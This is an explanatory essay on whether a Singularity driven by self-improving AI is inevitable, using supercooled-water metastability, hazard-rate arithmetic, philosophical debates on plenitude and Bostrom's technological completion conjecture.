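# Is the Singularity inevitable, and why do forecasters disagree about self-improving AI?

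## What does it mean to call the Singularity metastable?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical rapid transition to a world shaped by greater-than-human intelligence. Most people who expect one think it would come through artificial intelligence (AI) that is good enough at AI research to build better AI, which then builds even better AI. Some of them argue that the laws of physics allow this runaway improvement, that it will therefore happen sooner or later, and that it hasn't happened yet only because nothing has set it off. Their opponents reply that it depends on decisions people could make differently, or that AI research may yield too little improvement for a runaway to start.

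Three claims about the Singularity are easy to confuse: that it can happen, that it will happen eventually, and that it will happen soon. Each needs its own argument. Someone could be certain that it will happen eventually and have no idea whether to expect it in 2030 or 2500. One way to make the claim that it will happen eventually precise enough to test is to compare the present world to water that is cold enough to freeze but has not frozen.

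### What the words mean

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "Singularity" its present meaning. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology was about to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that this would be "a point where our old models must be discarded". He listed four ways it could happen: AI, computer networks that "wake up", people working so closely with computers that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

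Vinge credited the word itself to the mathematician John von Neumann, by way of a friend's recollection. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death, described a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Superhuman machines do not come into it, and Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. (Just before this, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science altogether. So this early mention of the Singularity stands right next to a reason why it might never come.)

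The idea of these machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good defines it as a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that the first one would be built in the twentieth century.

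Later writers have split this idea into parts. *Superintelligence* is an AI system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, which is close to Good's machine. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a lower bar, AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though authors draw the line in different places. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating for a substantial period. If each round took longer than the one before, the process would still be recursive, but it would not be an explosion.

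Sources disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude developer Anthropic, requires a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, counts any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the improved systems then help more. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which counts an improvement only if it raises the system's capacity to improve, not just its score on some task. Because these definitions differ so much, some disagreements that look factual are partly about what the term means. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes the claim "We are in the Singularity" and reports in the same article that the industry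 has not achieved full recursive self-improvement.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reviewed the careful accounts of the Singularity and found three elements in all of them: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Discontinuity is the one that matters for metastability, and some people dispute it. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies that the discontinuity is anything special.

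The break does not require anything to become infinite. A singularity in the mathematical sense is growth that shoots up towards a vertical line on the graph. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that this is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, because the time to complete each feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can outpace any exponential without approaching such a line. Eden instead traces the metaphor to black holes and the horizon beyond which an outside observer can see nothing.

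### How supercooled water freezes

Very clean water, cooled gently, stays liquid well below 0 °C, and small droplets can stay liquid down to nearly −40 °C. If somebody then knocks the bottle or drops in an ice crystal, freezing spreads through the water in seconds.

Physicists call the cold liquid *metastable* because it resists small disturbances but can turn into ice, a more stable state, if a large enough disturbance carries it over a barrier. Molecules in the liquid constantly stick together into specks of ice. Freezing more water onto a speck releases energy, but enlarging its surface takes energy. The energy released grows with the cube of the speck's radius, while the energy needed for the surface grows only with the square. Growth therefore takes more energy than it releases until the speck reaches a critical size. Smaller specks melt again, while larger ones keep growing. The barrier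 is the energy needed to reach the critical size, and the trigger is whatever gets a speck there, which may be just the random motion of molecules. A grain of dust instead lowers the barrier, by providing a surface on which ice can form with less energy.

The formula for how often this happens is old. *Kramers's escape rate problem within a non-Markovian description* (2019) traces it to the chemist Svante Arrhenius, who found the pattern in reaction data in the late nineteenth century, and to the physicist Hendrik Kramers, who in 1940 modelled it as a jostled particle trying to climb out of a well:

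rate of escape = A × exp(−barrier / noise)

Here "noise" is the typical energy of the random jostling, and A is roughly how often the jostling pushes the system toward the barrier. The exponential makes the escape rate very sensitive to the barrier's height. Suppose the system gets one push a minute. If the barrier is 20 times the noise, the system escapes on average after about 485 million pushes, or some 920 years. If the barrier is only 10 times the noise, the average wait is about 22,000 pushes, or 15 days. Halving the barrier therefore makes escape e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times faster, and doubling the noise would have the same effect.

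*Poisson-noise induced escape from a metastable state* (2010) notes that the escape rate is also constant once the particle has settled into its well, for as long as escape remains rare. A statistician would call this a constant *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without the event is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that it happens within the century is about 63%. The yearly chances do not add up to 100% because each later year counts only if the event has not already happened. When the hazard is constant, the time already passed does not make the event more likely, so a bottle that has stood for a week at −5 °C is no nearer to freezing than it was on the first day.

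### The present world as the cold liquid

Strictly speaking, the metastable state would be the present world, not the Singularity, which is the more stable state the world would pass into. The barrier between them would be the remaining technical difficulty and any deliberate restraint. The trigger could be a new idea, a training run that turns out better than anyone planned, or one government's decision to stop holding back. "More stable" means only that the new state would be harder to leave, not that it would be better.

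"Metastable" is an analogy here, not an established term for the present world's relation to the Singularity. Vinge did express the idea behind it. He expected the "precipitating event" to surprise even the researchers, and imagined them protesting that they were only adjusting some parameters. He also compared the process to an avalanche, which a small disturbance can start.

Others compare the Singularity to a phase transition, a change such as freezing or boiling. Finney (2001), in the mailing-list post *Phase transitions and Singularities*, likened it to bubbles forming at the bottom of a pan, with a small group going through the Singularity and the change spreading outwards from there. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) also compares the Singularity to a phase transition, one that occurs at a critical threshold. A phase transition need not involve any waiting, so calling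 the Singularity metastable adds the claim that conditions are already right and only the push is missing.

Finney himself called the comparison "somewhat ill-fitting", and he noted that water can turn from liquid to gas without boiling. The line between the two phases ends at a high enough pressure and temperature, and water can be taken around that end point. A "soft" Singularity would likewise have no barrier and no trigger, and people would pass through it gradually and notice only afterwards.

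### A climb, a fork and a warm bottle

The most common rival picture is a steady climb towards a threshold. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, describes the nuclear version. As engineers add fissile material to a pile, little happens until it reaches critical mass, and then the chain reaction runs far faster than the people who assembled the pile can act. Perhaps intelligence accumulates in the same way until it begins to improve itself.

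Grace treats the leap in bomb power, to 4,500 times the potency of earlier explosives by 1945, as a separate matter. It came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, which has no obvious counterpart in AI. The history of the bomb therefore gives little reason to expect AI to develop as abruptly.

Chance matters much less in this picture than in the supercooled bottle. The risk of a runaway is close to zero until the pile reaches critical mass, however long one waits, and then jumps so high that the runaway starts almost at once. The date therefore depends on how fast people add material, and anyone who knew the critical mass could predict when the pile would reach it. Vinge arrived at his dates this way, by extending the steady curve of hardware progress, and he used the avalanche to describe how the Singularity would start.

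Another possibility is that history reaches a point where people choose whether the Singularity happens. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) allows that there may be "bifurcation points" where technological development could go either way, though he also offers the opposing conjecture that continued research would eventually reach all the important capabilities. Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and says that what comes next depends on whether the trend continues and on what people decide to do if it does. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that AI is nearing a critical threshold, which humanity need not cross.

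The fork and the metastable world can look alike, since in both the Singularity is possible and has not happened. They differ in whether a refusal lasts. At a true fork, a society that decides against the Singularity has settled the matter, and most of the hazard falls around the time of the decision. In a metastable world, refusing once is not enough, because the same barrier has to hold every year against everyone who might want to cross it. Vinge did not believe in the fork, because he thought competition would always lead somebody to go ahead.

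Last, the present may be stable, so that no trigger could start a Singularity. An ice crystal dropped into water at 5 °C melts, because the water has no more stable state to change into. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives reasons to think AI might be similar. Human intelligence is one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and it need not be a tipping point. Believers answer that humans are special because they can build things that amplify their own intelligence. The paper replies that this assumes human intelligence is enough to start the process, which is what is in dispute. It adds that even a superhuman AI might not be capable enough to set off a Singularity, a possibility that usually gets too little attention.

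Vinge described what this possibility would look like. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress. The result would be a golden age, but also "an end of progress". Anthropic describes a milder version, which it considers unlikely, in which today's exponential trends turn out to be S-curves and flatten.

Liquid water at −5 °C looks the same as water at 5 °C. A thermometer can distinguish them because physicists know the temperature at which water freezes. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for the Singularity. Decades without a Singularity are what we would expect in either a stable world or a metastable one with a high barrier.

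### Molecules do not look over the barrier

*Overcoming Barriers* (2025) explains that in physics, friction, noise and the shape of the barrier determine the escape rate, and whatever lies beyond the top has no effect. People, however, can act on what they expect to find there. They can raise the barrier with laws and treaties if they expect a catastrophe, or spend money to lower it if they expect wealth or military advantage, and different countries may do both at once. Thousands of researchers are also deliberately looking for the lowest point in the barrier, whereas physical noise is undirected. This is where the analogy fits worst, and it affects the conclusion because the formula gives a constant hazard only if the barrier stays where it is.

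The two parts of the barrier also change differently. Technical difficulty mostly falls, because published results accumulate and people seldom forget them, while restraint can strengthen or weaken. A better comparison might therefore be a bottle of water that is still cooling. The barrier to freezing shrinks as the temperature drops, and near −40 °C it is so low that ordinary molecular motion freezes the water almost at once, without an outside trigger. At that point the metastable picture becomes the threshold picture, and waiting for a trigger no longer explains when the change happens.

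The formula also doesn't supply any numbers for AI. A chemist can measure an escape rate by watching an enormous number of molecules, but we have only one history to observe. Nobody has a unit for the barrier around recursive self-improvement or for the noise that might push us over it, so the factor of 22,000 illustrates how steep the exponential is and is not an estimate about AI. The noise may also be of an unfamiliar kind. Breakthroughs come in bursts, which is closer to the case in the 2010 paper on Poisson noise, where a particle escapes when a large enough burst of kicks pushes it over the barrier.

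The bottle comparison shows that the sooner-or-later argument depends on the hazard not falling too quickly. A constant hazard, however small, makes the event all but certain given enough time. But if people can keep raising the barrier fast enough, the hazard shrinks from year to year and the event may never happen.

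## Does everything that is physically possible eventually happen?

According to an old philosophical idea, every genuine possibility comes true given unlimited time. If this were right, showing that the laws of physics allow a Singularity would be enough to show that one is coming, without any hazard rate. Philosophers have argued over the idea since antiquity, and physicists have a similar-sounding slogan, but neither gives us a prediction about AI. A weaker claim has been proved, and the proof shows what is needed besides possibility.

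The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy named the *principle of plenitude* in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). His definition, quoted in the Evolving Thoughts blog post *nature makes no leaps*, includes the assumption that "no genuine potentiality of being can remain unfulfilled". Lovejoy was thinking mainly of the variety of living things. Kragh (2019), in *Physics and the Totalitarian Principle*, distinguishes a static version, in which everything possible already exists, from one that became popular in the late eighteenth century, in which everything possible exists at some time. Only the second version bears on the Singularity. Kragh points out that nobody can test it, because "at some time" covers all of the past and future. A prediction that the Singularity will happen eventually has the same defect, because no number of years without one would prove it wrong.

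### The coat that wore out

Ancient philosophers tended to think that every general kind of possibility would be realised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Modality* (1999), one of their ways of understanding "possible" was simply "at least sometimes the case", with "impossible" meaning "never the case". The Finnish philosopher Hintikka, in *Kant on "The Great Chain of Being"*, gives a careful formulation: no possibility can remain unfulfilled through an infinity of time. (He also thinks Lovejoy got the history "upside down" by crediting the principle to Plato and denying it to Aristotle.)

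Something like this idea appears in Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, where he objects to anyone who says that a thing "is capable of being but will not be". If we allowed that, he argues, nothing would count as impossible. Someone could claim that the diagonal of a square can be measured exactly in units of its side, but never will be.

But in *On Interpretation*, Aristotle also seems to allow that some possible things never happen. A coat that could be cut in half may wear out without ever being cut. He uses this example to argue against fatalism, the view that whatever happens had to happen. He says that deliberation and action help cause the future, so some events can go either way.

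Hintikka, in *Aristotelian Infinity*, thinks the two passages do not conflict. When the coat perishes, so does the chance to cut it, so this possibility does not go unfulfilled through infinite time. But his reading has a serious drawback. According to von Barandy (2013), in *How to Save Aristotle from Modal Collapse*, it commits Aristotle to the view that whatever is always true is necessarily true.

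Aristotle's example of a coat that could be cut up but wears out first applies to the Singularity. Humanity might be able to build self-improving AI and still die out before doing so. There may also be no infinity of time in which to build anything. Even if Hintikka's careful version of the principle is true, and no genuine possibility stays unrealized through infinite time, we can't use it to predict what one species will do before it dies out.

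Some possibilities also exclude each other. Humanity could die out without ever having a Singularity, or it could have one first. Both look possible today, but at most one can happen in our history. Both might happen somewhere if there were endless worlds, or if history repeated endlessly.

Diodorus Cronus, a logician who died around 284 BCE, had a way to avoid this difficulty, which was to deny that the losing possibility was ever possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diodorus Cronus* reconstructs his Master Argument from three statements that cannot all be true:

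- Every past truth is necessary.
- Nothing impossible follows from something possible.
- Something is possible that neither is true nor ever will be.

Diodorus accepted that past truths are necessary and that the impossible never follows from the possible, and he rejected the claim that some possibilities never come true. The encyclopedia illustrates the reasoning with a man who did no gymnastics as a child. Suppose he could still become an Olympic gymnast. Then he must have trained in childhood, but he didn't, and it is too late to change that. The supposition leads to something impossible, so he cannot become an Olympic gymnast. Other ancient logicians avoided Diodorus's conclusion. Panthoides denied that past truths are necessary, and the Stoic Chrysippus denied that the impossible never follows from the possible.

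Diodorus defined "possible" as "true now or true later". This makes the principle of plenitude, that everything possible eventually happens, true by definition. But it also makes the principle useless for forecasting, because we would have to know whether the Singularity will happen before we could call it possible. A physicist who shows that no law of nature rules out a self-improving machine has shown only that it is physically possible, which is a much weaker claim.

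Hintikka makes the general point that the principle is an equation, with possibilities on one side and what actually happens on the other. You can balance it by believing in a very rich world or by believing in very few possibilities. Philosophers found it harder to maintain as their list of possibilities grew. Kant accepted it in 1755, when he wrote that matter would realise everything possible in the course of eternity, and had rejected it by 1770. (He later took it back in a restricted form, for things that people could possibly experience.)

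Long before Kant, Augustine gave a reason why something possible might never happen. He held that God chose the actual world over others that God could have created but did not want to. Even without the theology, a possible event that depends on someone's choice may never happen, however much time passes, because nobody makes that choice.

### "Anything that can happen does happen"

Physicists often call the slogan "everything not forbidden is compulsory" the totalitarian principle and credit it to Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed quarks. Kragh shows that the credit is mostly a myth. In a 1956 footnote, Gell-Mann wrote that among particles that interact through the strong nuclear force, any process that the conservation laws permit does take place "with appreciable probability". He compared this to a totalitarian state in which anything not compulsory is forbidden, which reverses the slogan.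 He also called the assumption "somewhat dangerous", since there might be undiscovered laws. The familiar wording appears in T. H. White's novel *The Once and Future King* (1958), on a notice in an ants' nest.

The physicist Kenneth Ford turned this idea into a general rule in the early 1960s: "Anything that *can* happen *does* happen." Ford had quantum mechanics in mind, where the rule is well justified. Quantum mechanics gives each permitted process some probability, which is the same for all identical particles, and there are enormous numbers of those particles.

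An event that is extremely unlikely for any one particle can still happen regularly among enough of them. Some theories predict that protons decay, and experiments have shown that their half-life, if they have one, is longer than about 10³⁴ years, which is far longer than the age of the universe. But 50,000 tonnes of water contain roughly 1.7 × 10³⁴ protons, so if the half-life were exactly 10³⁴ years, about one of them would decay every year.

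The philosopher Mario Bunge stated the condition when he proposed that "all consistent repetitive chance events" are likely to occur in the long run. The Singularity is not repetitive in that sense, because we have only one Earth and one history. Research projects differ from one another, and each one changes the conditions for the next. People also have to decide to build self-improving AI. Ford himself did not mean the rule to cover every imaginable state of affairs. Venus has no moon, although no physical law forbids it from having one.

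Even within physics, the slogan is false if taken literally. Kragh's example is large atoms made entirely of antimatter, which known laws allow but which do not exist in nature. Another is the magnetic monopole, a particle with only a north or only a south magnetic pole. Paul Dirac showed in 1931 that quantum theory allows it and wrote that one would be surprised "if Nature had made no use of it". Physicists have searched for one since the 1960s without success.

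A defender of the slogan might point to things that people have made but nature never produced. In the late 1960s the Russian physicist Victor Veselago worked out that a material could have a negative refractive index and would bend light the opposite way from glass. Somebody made one about forty years later. Physicists have also made small amounts of antihydrogen, the simplest anti-atom. These cases are much closer to AI than proton decay is. They show that possible things can come into existence when capable people want them enough, but only if those people keep wanting them and keep working.

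Physicists have got more out of the slogan by reasoning backwards, from the fact that something doesn't happen to a law that forbids it. In the early 1960s, theory predicted that about one muon in 10,000 should decay into an electron and a photon, but careful experiments found none that did. Leon Lederman and his colleagues inferred that some unknown law forbade the decay. The explanation turned out to be that there were two kinds of neutrino, not one as physicists had assumed. We can't use the same argument to infer that something forbids the Singularity from the fact that it hasn't happened, because nobody has a comparable estimate of how many Singularities to expect by 2026.

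### When a hazard adds up to certainty

The part of the old idea that has a proof concerns the hazard rate, which may now change from year to year.

Divide the time between now and some later date T into short intervals. If the hazard during an interval is h and the interval has length Δt, the chance of getting through it without the event is about 1 − hΔt. For small numbers this is almost the same as exp(−hΔt). To get through the whole period one must get through every interval, so we multiply these chances together, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. The result is

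chance that the event has happened by T = 1 − exp(−H)

where H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period. H is not a probability and can be larger than 1. An H of 0.7 gives a chance of about 50%, an H of 3 gives 95%, and an H of 4.6 gives 99%. The chance approaches certainty only if H grows without limit.

"Possible" does not imply "will happen", even if "possible" means that the hazard is above zero in every future year. An endless list of positive numbers can have a finite sum. For example, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. If the yearly hazards shrink like that, the event may never happen, even though it always remains possible.

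Three cases with invented numbers show how much depends on this.

If the hazard stays constant at 1% a year, the cumulative hazard H rises by 1 every century without limit. The chance that the event has happened reaches 99% after about 460 years and keeps approaching 100%.

Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years, perhaps because a ban on the most dangerous research becomes steadily harder to evade. The total hazard over all future time is then 0.01 × 50 / ln 2, or about 0.72, so the chance that the event *ever* happens is 1 − exp(−0.72), or about 51%. Of that, 42 percentage points come from the first century and fewer than 10 from all the time after it.

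Finally, suppose the hazard of a Singularity stays at 1% a year for as long as humanity exists, but humanity also has a 0.5% yearly risk of going extinct first. In any year the Singularity is twice as likely as extinction, so the chance that it comes first is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.005), or two in three. If both risks were ten times smaller, the average wait would be ten times longer, but this chance would stay the same because it depends only on the ratio of the two risks.

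A falling hazard leaves the event uncertain only if it falls quickly enough. Suppose the hazard is 1/(100 + t), where t is the number of years from now. It starts at 1% as before, drops to 0.5% after a century and keeps falling towards zero. But H still grows without limit, though very slowly, so the event is certain to happen eventually.

| Hazard of a Singularity | Within 100 years | Within 500 years | Within 10,000 years | Ever |
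|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, constant | 63% | 99% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 50 years | 42% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 1/(100 + t) | 50% | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% a year, with a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction | 52% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Over the first century, the four cases give fairly similar probabilities, between 42% and 63%. People who disagree about whether the Singularity is inevitable could therefore give similar forecasts for 2126. People who agree that it is inevitable could also give very different forecasts, since somebody who assumes a constant hazard of 0.01% a year should be certain that the Singularity will happen eventually but put the chance for the next hundred years at only 1%.

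### Bostrom's four futures

Bostrom reasons this way in *The Future of Humanity*, without the formula. He sorts humanity's long-term prospects into four groups. The first is *extinction*. In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, never getting far above or below a certain level. In a *plateau*, technology levels off near today's level or somewhat higher. In *posthumanity*, technology or the economy develops so far that the human condition changes radically, for example because people live vastly longer or minds run on computers.

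His clearest statement concerns recurrent collapse. Each cycle has some chance of ending the pattern, either because civilisation reaches posthumanity or because it dies out. Unless that chance shrinks to zero fast enough, he writes, "with probability one the pattern will eventually be broken". This exception is the finite-sum case described above. If the chance were 10% in every cycle, the pattern would have a 99% chance of ending within 44 cycles.

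The argument is sound, but it doesn't prove that a Singularity is inevitable. It shows that humanity will leave the narrow band it is in, which could happen through extinction. Humanity could also become posthuman without a Singularity. Bostrom describes two routes to posthumanity, an abrupt one that he identifies with the Singularity hypothesis and a gradual one. A civilisation that took a thousand years to become posthuman would satisfy his argument without any rapid transition.

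He thinks a plateau could last longer than recurrent collapse, because a plateau is compatible with complete stasis. His example is a very stable political system that has powerful tools of surveillance and population control and prefers the status quo. A voluntary halt to further development would last only if it bound every country and every underground group, and if nobody could overturn it for tens of thousands of years.

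By the formula, keeping the chance of a Singularity below 10% for 10,000 years would require an average hazard of less than about one in 95,000 a year. A government that reduced the hazard from 1% to 0.1% a year would greatly lower the risk to its own citizens and their grandchildren, but a Singularity within 10,000 years would still be practically certain.

Bostrom adds that the methods needed to enforce this stasis, such as mind control or total surveillance, might change human life so much that the result would itself count as posthuman. This is a good objection to the plateau as he defines it, but it doesn't support the claim that the Singularity is inevitable. A world government that read everyone's thoughts to prevent AI research might well be posthuman in his sense and still prevent the Singularity.

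### What the inference needs besides possibility

Even if the Singularity is possible, concluding that it will happen requires assuming that the hazard persists, that there is enough time for it to add up, and that no absorbing outcome comes first. An absorbing outcome, such as extinction, is one that is permanent once reached.

Enough time is the easiest condition to grant. Even if the chance of a Singularity were only 0.01% each year, the cumulative chance would reach 99% after about 46,000 years. That is much longer than recorded history but well within the 100,000-year horizon Bostrom uses when discussing extinction. Time would be too short only if the annual chance were tiny. At one in a million a year, the cumulative chance after 100,000 years would be just under 10%.

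It is harder to judge whether the hazard persists. Physical possibility does not guarantee that it is above zero to begin with. A solid gold statue of Diodorus as tall as the Eiffel Tower is physically possible, but nobody is going to build one. AI is different because many people badly want better AI and are working on it. As long as that remains true and research can reach the goal at all, it is hard to see why the hazard would shrink by itself, especially since accumulating knowledge pushes it up.

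So if the hazard falls, it is probably because people hold back more and more effectively or because research runs out of useful improvements. Under Bostrom's completion conjecture, research would not run out before it had reached every important capability that is possible. Holding back would also have to start early, because the chance that the Singularity ever happens depends on the hazard added up over all years. If the hazard halves every 50 years, that chance is 97% when the hazard starts at 5% a year and 7% when it starts at 0.1%.

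Stasis would be an absorbing outcome if it were permanent, but extinction is a clearer case. Among the estimates Bostrom collects, the philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Spread evenly over those periods, these risks come to about 0.07% and 0.7% a year. If a Singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it comes before extinction is 93% using Leslie's estimate and 59% using Rees's.

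Both figures are shaky. Leslie's rests partly on the controversial "Doomsday argument", and Bostrom suspects that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. He also counts superintelligent machines among the possible causes of extinction. If such machines killed everyone after a Singularity, extinction would not have come first, so an estimate that includes this case overstates the risk that extinction prevents a Singularity.

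The yearly risk of extinction may not stay constant either. Bostrom suggests that it could drop sharply once there are self-sustaining space colonies. If people founded them before a Singularity, and the yearly chance of a Singularity did not change, extinction would be less likely to come first.

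## Would continued research reach superintelligence by whatever path it took?

If superintelligence is possible, and humanity survives for a very long time without ever stopping research, Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* gives a reason to think that someone will eventually build it. This applies even if researchers favour other work, such as medicine, rockets and better batteries. If Bostrom is right, their choices can speed up or delay superintelligence, but can't prevent it unless research stops.

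### The completion conjecture

Bostrom conjectures that if scientific and technological development does "not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". By a possible technology he means one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* drops the words "important basic", so its version covers every capability the laws of physics allow. That version is much harder to believe, since physics presumably allows capabilities too trivial for anyone to develop.

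Bostrom doesn't define "basic", but a sensible reading is that flight is a basic capability and the Boeing 747 is one technology that provides it. The conjecture applies to the capability. If Bostrom is right, people would eventually have flown even without the Wright brothers or the 747.

He describes two ways people could reach a capability they had neglected. They might get to it through another technology, or general progress in instruments and understanding might make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". Neural networks are a fair example of the second. Few AI researchers worked on them in the 1990s and 2000s, but chip companies were building ever faster graphics processors for video games. In 2012 a team of three used two of those processors to train a network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

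Bostrom describes how the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be possible but so difficult that people would never reach it, however long they tried. For example, the technology might be an enormously complex system in which any error is fatal, and which engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from parts they had tested separately. A long series of hard but feasible steps would not make a capability unreachable, because completing them would only take a long time.

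Alternatively, people might be able to develop a technology but never do it, even as research in general continues, perhaps because they choose to hold back or aren't interested.

Bostrom also separates obtaining a capability from using it. People may use a capability in many different ways or not at all. A civilisation that knew how to build superintelligence but never built it would satisfy the conjecture without having a Singularity.

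### Inventions that several people made

If the path of research matters little, people working separately should keep arriving at the same inventions. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in 1922. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples by 1961, according to the technology writer Brian Potter in (Roughly) Daily. Merton also noticed that people had been independently discovering this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century.

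In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated *and* a good number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. Bostrom's conjecture is bolder because it also covers problems that hardly anyone is working on.

Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argues that even the most famous inventions follow the pattern. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day. At least eight people developed steamboats at around the same time, and Robert Fulton, who got the credit, patented his decades after some of the others. Lemley gives several reasons. Inventors respond to the same demand, they start from the same earlier work, and the laws of physics allow only so many solutions. When batteries suddenly get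 cheaper, many people think of the same portable gadgets. (John Howells and Ron Katznelson dispute his facts about Edison, the Wrights and Watt in *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011).)

But a list of inventions that several people made independently doesn't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects estimates of the rate, and they are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy infers a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of the proteins. Only about 0.02% of US patent applications were involved in formal disputes about who invented first.

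Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody has done so after 20 years.

This is mostly evidence about how soon someone finds a dropped idea, so it hurts Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. At a constant 2.5% a year, the chance that somebody finds the idea passes 50% after about 27 years and 95% after about 118. But the rate may not stay constant, and Clancy thinks it could rise or fall. It could rise if researchers fill in the knowledge around a missed idea and make it easier to spot, or fall if they move on to other subjects. Bostrom's argument depends on the rate usually rising.

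Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because more people look for them. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it stays missing for 20 years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that the central ideas in science are robust but the minor ones are not. The worrying cases are important ideas that don't look important beforehand, because few people try to find them.

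People can already see that superintelligence would be important. I. J. Good explained why in the 1960s, and several companies now say openly that they want to build it. Researchers therefore won't neglect the goal, but they might neglect an idea needed to reach it. If that idea currently looks like a curiosity from an unfashionable corner of mathematics, superintelligence could be decades away even with thousands of people working on AI.

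The ideal test would be to rerun history and see whether the same inventions appeared in roughly the same order. Kevin Kelly considers this question in *Progression of the Inevitable* and points to ancient continents that had little or no contact, whose technologies, he says, converged on a set order. Modern science gives less clear evidence of convergence. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and Clancy reports that the two sides' papers drifted further apart in subject each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might be able to help. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. Two large scientific communities can therefore know quite different things for decades, but neither separation lasted long enough to show whether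 they would have converged in the end.

### Carts, steam and the Moon

Potter has also tried to measure how long inventions take to appear once they are possible. In the essay that (Roughly) Daily excerpts, he asked the AI model Claude to estimate when people could first have made each of 166 major inventions. Of these, 90% appeared within 50 years of the date when Claude thought they had become straightforward. Thirty appeared more than a century after they had become plausible, including eight that took more than a thousand years. All but one of those thirty predate 1900, so the delays seem to be getting shorter.

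Potter says he wouldn't swear to the accuracy of these estimates, which are an AI's best guesses. A worse problem for testing Bostrom's conjecture is that the list includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it can't show how many possible inventions never get made. The 166 would leave out anything that people could have built in Roman times but still haven't thought of, and anything too difficult ever to build.

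A society can evidently understand a principle for centuries without putting it to its obvious use. Centuries before Europeans arrived, people in what is now Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels, but as far as archaeologists know, nobody there built a cart. The usual explanation is that they had no horses or oxen to pull one. That can't be the whole explanation, since people can push a wheelbarrow themselves. We don't know whether Mesoamericans would have built carts given another thousand years, because the Spanish conquest intervened.

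In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun as steam shot out of two bent pipes. The first commercially successful steam engine with a piston, Thomas Newcomen's, began pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than 1,600 years later. Hero's ball did no useful work, and Newcomen's engine used a different principle, so the Romans did not simply ignore a working steam engine. Newcomen's engine condensed steam to make a partial vacuum, and air pressure then pushed the piston down.

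*What if they gave an industrial revolution and nobody came*, a review of the economic historian Robert Allen's work, explains that even that engine burned so much fuel that it was profitable only where fuel was very cheap. England's coal-producing counties had more reason to mechanise than anywhere else in the world. So the 1,600-year wait may not have been abnormally long, in which case it needs no explanation by the standard of Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*

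Hero's device is therefore rather good evidence for Bostrom's view, because people did get useful power from steam, though indirectly, through mine drainage and experiments with air pressure. It gives very little support to the idea that a working demonstration means a practical version is close.

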